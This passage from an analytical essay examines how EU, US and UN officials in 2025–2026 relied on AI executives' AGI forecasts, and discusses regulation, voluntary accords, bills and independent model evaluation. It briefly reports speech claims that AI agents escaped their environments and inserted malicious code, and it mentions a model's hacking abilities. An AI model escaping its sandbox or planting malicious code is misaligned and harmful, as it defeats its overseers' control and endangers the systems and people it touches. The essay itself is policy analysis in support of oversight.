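The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission what the statement was based on. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission took about three months to answer. It cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named Amodei, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal.

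On November 10, 73 scientists sent von der Leyen a letter asking her to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). More than 200 had signed the letter within a week. It called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). The scientists also asked her to examine such claims rigorously and get independent scientific advice (CADE, *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*). They argued that relying on executives could undermine the Commission's ability to regulate the executives' companies (Combs, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, 2025).

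The quoted passage names the three executives but not Bengio, who had no AI products to sell. The Commission also named him as a source, which weakens the charge that it listened only to interested parties, although its other three named sources ran companies that gain from high expectations.

The ICCL then complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in the Commission's answer came from ChatGPT. The Commission replied that its staff use AI with human oversight, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. Such a link suggests someone used ChatGPT to look for a source, not that ChatGPT wrote the answer. But officials may have looked for some of the sources after the speech, in which case the four names aren't evidence of who had persuaded them.

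A Commission spokesperson denied that the Commission was predicting human-level AI the following year, and said it meant only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", as quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. This is partly fair, because von der Leyen had said "approach", and some of the coverage made her claim stronger. MLex wrote that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning, and Combs said her remark was about superintelligence, a word she hadn't used in the speech. But the spokesperson also dropped the date, which the scientists most wanted von der Leyen to justify.

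The year she named ends in a few weeks, and her prediction has proved more accurate than the letter. According to CADE, the signatories said that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. Since then, an unreleased OpenAI system has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Models still answer easy questions inconsistently and have shown poor judgment in designing evaluations, so it is fair to say that they "approach" human-level reasoning but still too strong to say that they reach it.

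The signatories' complaint about her sources is separate from whether the forecast comes true. An official who repeats an interested party's forecast and turns out to be right is still no better able to tell whether the next one is wrong.

### Testimony and submissions in Washington

When Altman testified to senators in May 2023, he gave no date for AGI but proposed a federal agency to license models above a certain level of capability. Richard Blumenthal, the senator chairing the hearing, read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs and asked about them, and Altman answered that question. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published its post about superintelligence, which gave a ten-year window.

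That July, Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two to three years, AI might supply the missing steps that would let many more people carry out large biological attacks. A claim like this is more useful to lawmakers than a date for AGI, because evaluators can test whether models can help with such attacks. In May 2025, Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with biological weapons.

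By then Altman was asking for much less regulation. He had said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive before President Trump's term ended, yet in May he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous. These views can be compatible, since someone who thinks AGI is close may fear losing to China more than releasing a dangerous model. But a senator who accepted Altman's timeline would have needed more than that to decide whether to support licensing.

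In its submission for the 2025 AI Action Plan, Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI would arrive during Trump's term, and asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and government testing of models for national security risks. OpenAI relied more on competition with China in its submission, and asked for relief from state laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material. The plan, published in July 2025, promised faster permits for data centers and federal evaluations of frontier models, but gave no date for AGI. Both companies got some of what they asked for, but it is hard to say what difference Anthropic's forecast made, because officials who only wanted to stay ahead of China would have wanted most of those measures too.

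Some people in government repeated short timelines. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he wasn't sure AI would do almost every cognitive task within about four years, but that he expected something like it. The interview's headline was "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". In June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic told a House committee that the company expected truly transformative technology by the end of 2026.

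Two of Trump's advisers drew the opposite conclusion in August 2025, after the release of GPT-5 disappointed many people. David Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong, and Sriram Krishnan said events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI. One model release was weak evidence for either claim. Sacks and Krishnan had both been technology investors who opposed strict regulation, so their long timelines deserved some of the same suspicion as the executives' short ones.

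### Incidents and demonstrated abilities

The reasons officials gave in 2026 were more often about existing models.

| Date | What officials did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | von der Leyen called for a more flexible budget | a forecast |
| May 2026 | the Commission began assessing the implications of Claude Mythos Preview | its ability to find and exploit security flaws |
| June 2026 | American authorities made Anthropic block access to its latest models | national security concerns |
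| September 2026 | von der Leyen supported slowing AI development | incidents, and executives' advice |

The American order came before a G7 meeting at which von der Leyen told Amodei and others that Europe and the United States should be strong partners in AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News. A government could take Mythos's hacking abilities seriously regardless of when it expected AGI.

In her speech of September 16, 2026, von der Leyen cited AI agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code, according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). She also said that the chief executives of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down work on self-improving models. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said.

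Those people did not all agree. Altman and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's call to slow down, but the day before the speech Mark Zuckerberg argued that competition already gave the labs a reason to build safely, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*. Von der Leyen also promised to bring the leading labs together to discuss how governments could help them "pace the frontier". Stanciuc traces that phrase to Amodei's September essay, but Fortune (2026) had already reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary.

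Von der Leyen, who sixteen months earlier had used executives' claims to argue for spending money more flexibly, was now using them to argue for slower development. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". The incidents she cited were stronger evidence than the executives' claims, because investigators can establish what happened without trusting a chief executive's judgment about the future. But the incidents don't show how soon a worse one will come, so officials still need a forecast for that.

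### The accord and the bills

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), and an executive order issued the same day as the accord directed federal agencies to use it. The term covers even spam filters, so the accord's name isn't evidence that the White House accepts anyone's predicted date for superintelligence.

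Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Both deadlines are soon enough to matter even if the shortest timelines are right, but the companies' commitments are voluntary.

Congress is moving more slowly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, similar to what Altman proposed in 2023 and rejected in 2025. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government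 limit how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Altman has said early superintelligence could arrive by the end of that year. If the companies meet their dates, the evaluators will start work after the companies have handed much of their research over to AI. Legislators who fully believed the forecasts would presumably choose a shorter delay, but setting up a capable regulator takes time.

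### A one-year deadline at the United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has warned that "we may be the last generation able to set the terms" on which people and machines coexist (quoted in EEAS, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, 2026). A generation is about 25 years, so his warning is consistent with nearly every AGI forecast by an AI company leader and most forecasts by skeptics.

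His later proposal was more urgent. On November 23, 2026, he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Shane Legg thinks minimal AGI is more likely than not by the end of 2027, about five weeks after that deadline.

International bodies have rarely formed so quickly. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and its statute came into force about three years and eight months later, in July 1957. At that pace, the framework would be ready in the summer of 2030. Guterres's deadline therefore makes most sense as a way to get governments to start, and starting now would be sensible even if AGI did not arrive until the 2030s.

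### Whether officials should rely on company forecasts

The best argument for listening to executives is that governments are slow and AI companies often see new abilities first. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021, before ChatGPT came out, but the Commission's AI Office could not start enforcing the rules for the most advanced models until August 2026. A government that waits for proof that AGI is near could easily need another five years to respond.

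Governments also lack people who can judge the technology. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office...* About 30 times as many lab employees signed the July statement. When the Commission chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former head of the software company SAP, as its envoy for industrial AI, it said in *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* that his expertise was "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission".

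Critics respond that industries capture their regulators through this kind of dependence. In The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), a group of organizations argued that Snabe had a conflict of interest that nothing could mitigate. The Commission said that it had checked for conflicts and that he would work unpaid. That doesn't remove any interest he has in other companies, but his job is to help European industry adopt AI, so the dispute has little to do with AGI forecasts in particular.

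The European Commission's AI Continent plan expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that such speculation distracts officials from the problems AI causes today. Data centers used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the EU wants to triple its data center capacity within five to seven years.

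Their evidence on present costs is stronger than their evidence that AGI forecasts caused those costs. They also count nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, but an institution its size would need them anyway. The plan to triple data center capacity is a better example, though ordinary demand for computing could justify much of it.

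Much of the disagreement is about what happens if the forecast is wrong. A flexible budget is still useful if AGI arrives ten years late. A team that can test models for dangerous abilities is too, since such models already exist. A data center built for AGI in 2028 might stand half empty if neither AGI nor enough ordinary customers arrived, and nearby residents would still have faced higher bills or pollution. An executive's word is enough to justify a flexible budget or a testing team, but a government should want independent evidence before backing a data center.

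### Evidence that governments could collect themselves

Companies can tell governments what their unreleased models can do. Anthropic briefed European Commission officials on the technical details of Mythos's hacking abilities, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. A briefing like this is much more useful than a forecast because officials can ask to see the test. But Anthropic chose to give the briefing, and a company with embarrassing findings could choose not to.

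Laws can limit companies' discretion over what they disclose. According to IAPP, the EU's AI Office can now check whether advanced models deployed in Europe have adequate safeguards, and an American executive order allows the government to evaluate models before deployment. Both arrangements center on deployment, but a company might never deploy an automated AI researcher because it could gain more by keeping it for its own work. California's SB 53 comes closer to covering such a system because it requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

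Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacks independent evaluation of the most powerful systems and cannot credibly say what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under meaningful human control. Von der Leyen partly addressed the first gap in her speech, *State of the Union 2026* (European Commission, 2026). She promised that the Commission would work with partner countries on evaluation, verification and early warning, but gave no dates.

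To get early warning of AGI, governments would need regular reports on how each company's internal models score on tests and how much AI is speeding up its research. METR has already collected both kinds of information at Anthropic. Officials would also have to compare companies, since one lab's numbers can be misleading, and keep the details secret enough that rivals couldn't use them.

They could do all of this without deciding what AGI means. Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that arguments over whether AI has reached AGI can be too "pedantic" and that what matters is how capable the models are. He has an interest in loose definitions, but his point mostly holds for regulators. They can tie a rule to capabilities that officials can test for, such as breaking into a hardened company network or doing most of a lab's research. If the rule instead applied once a company declared AGI, the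 company would control the timing.
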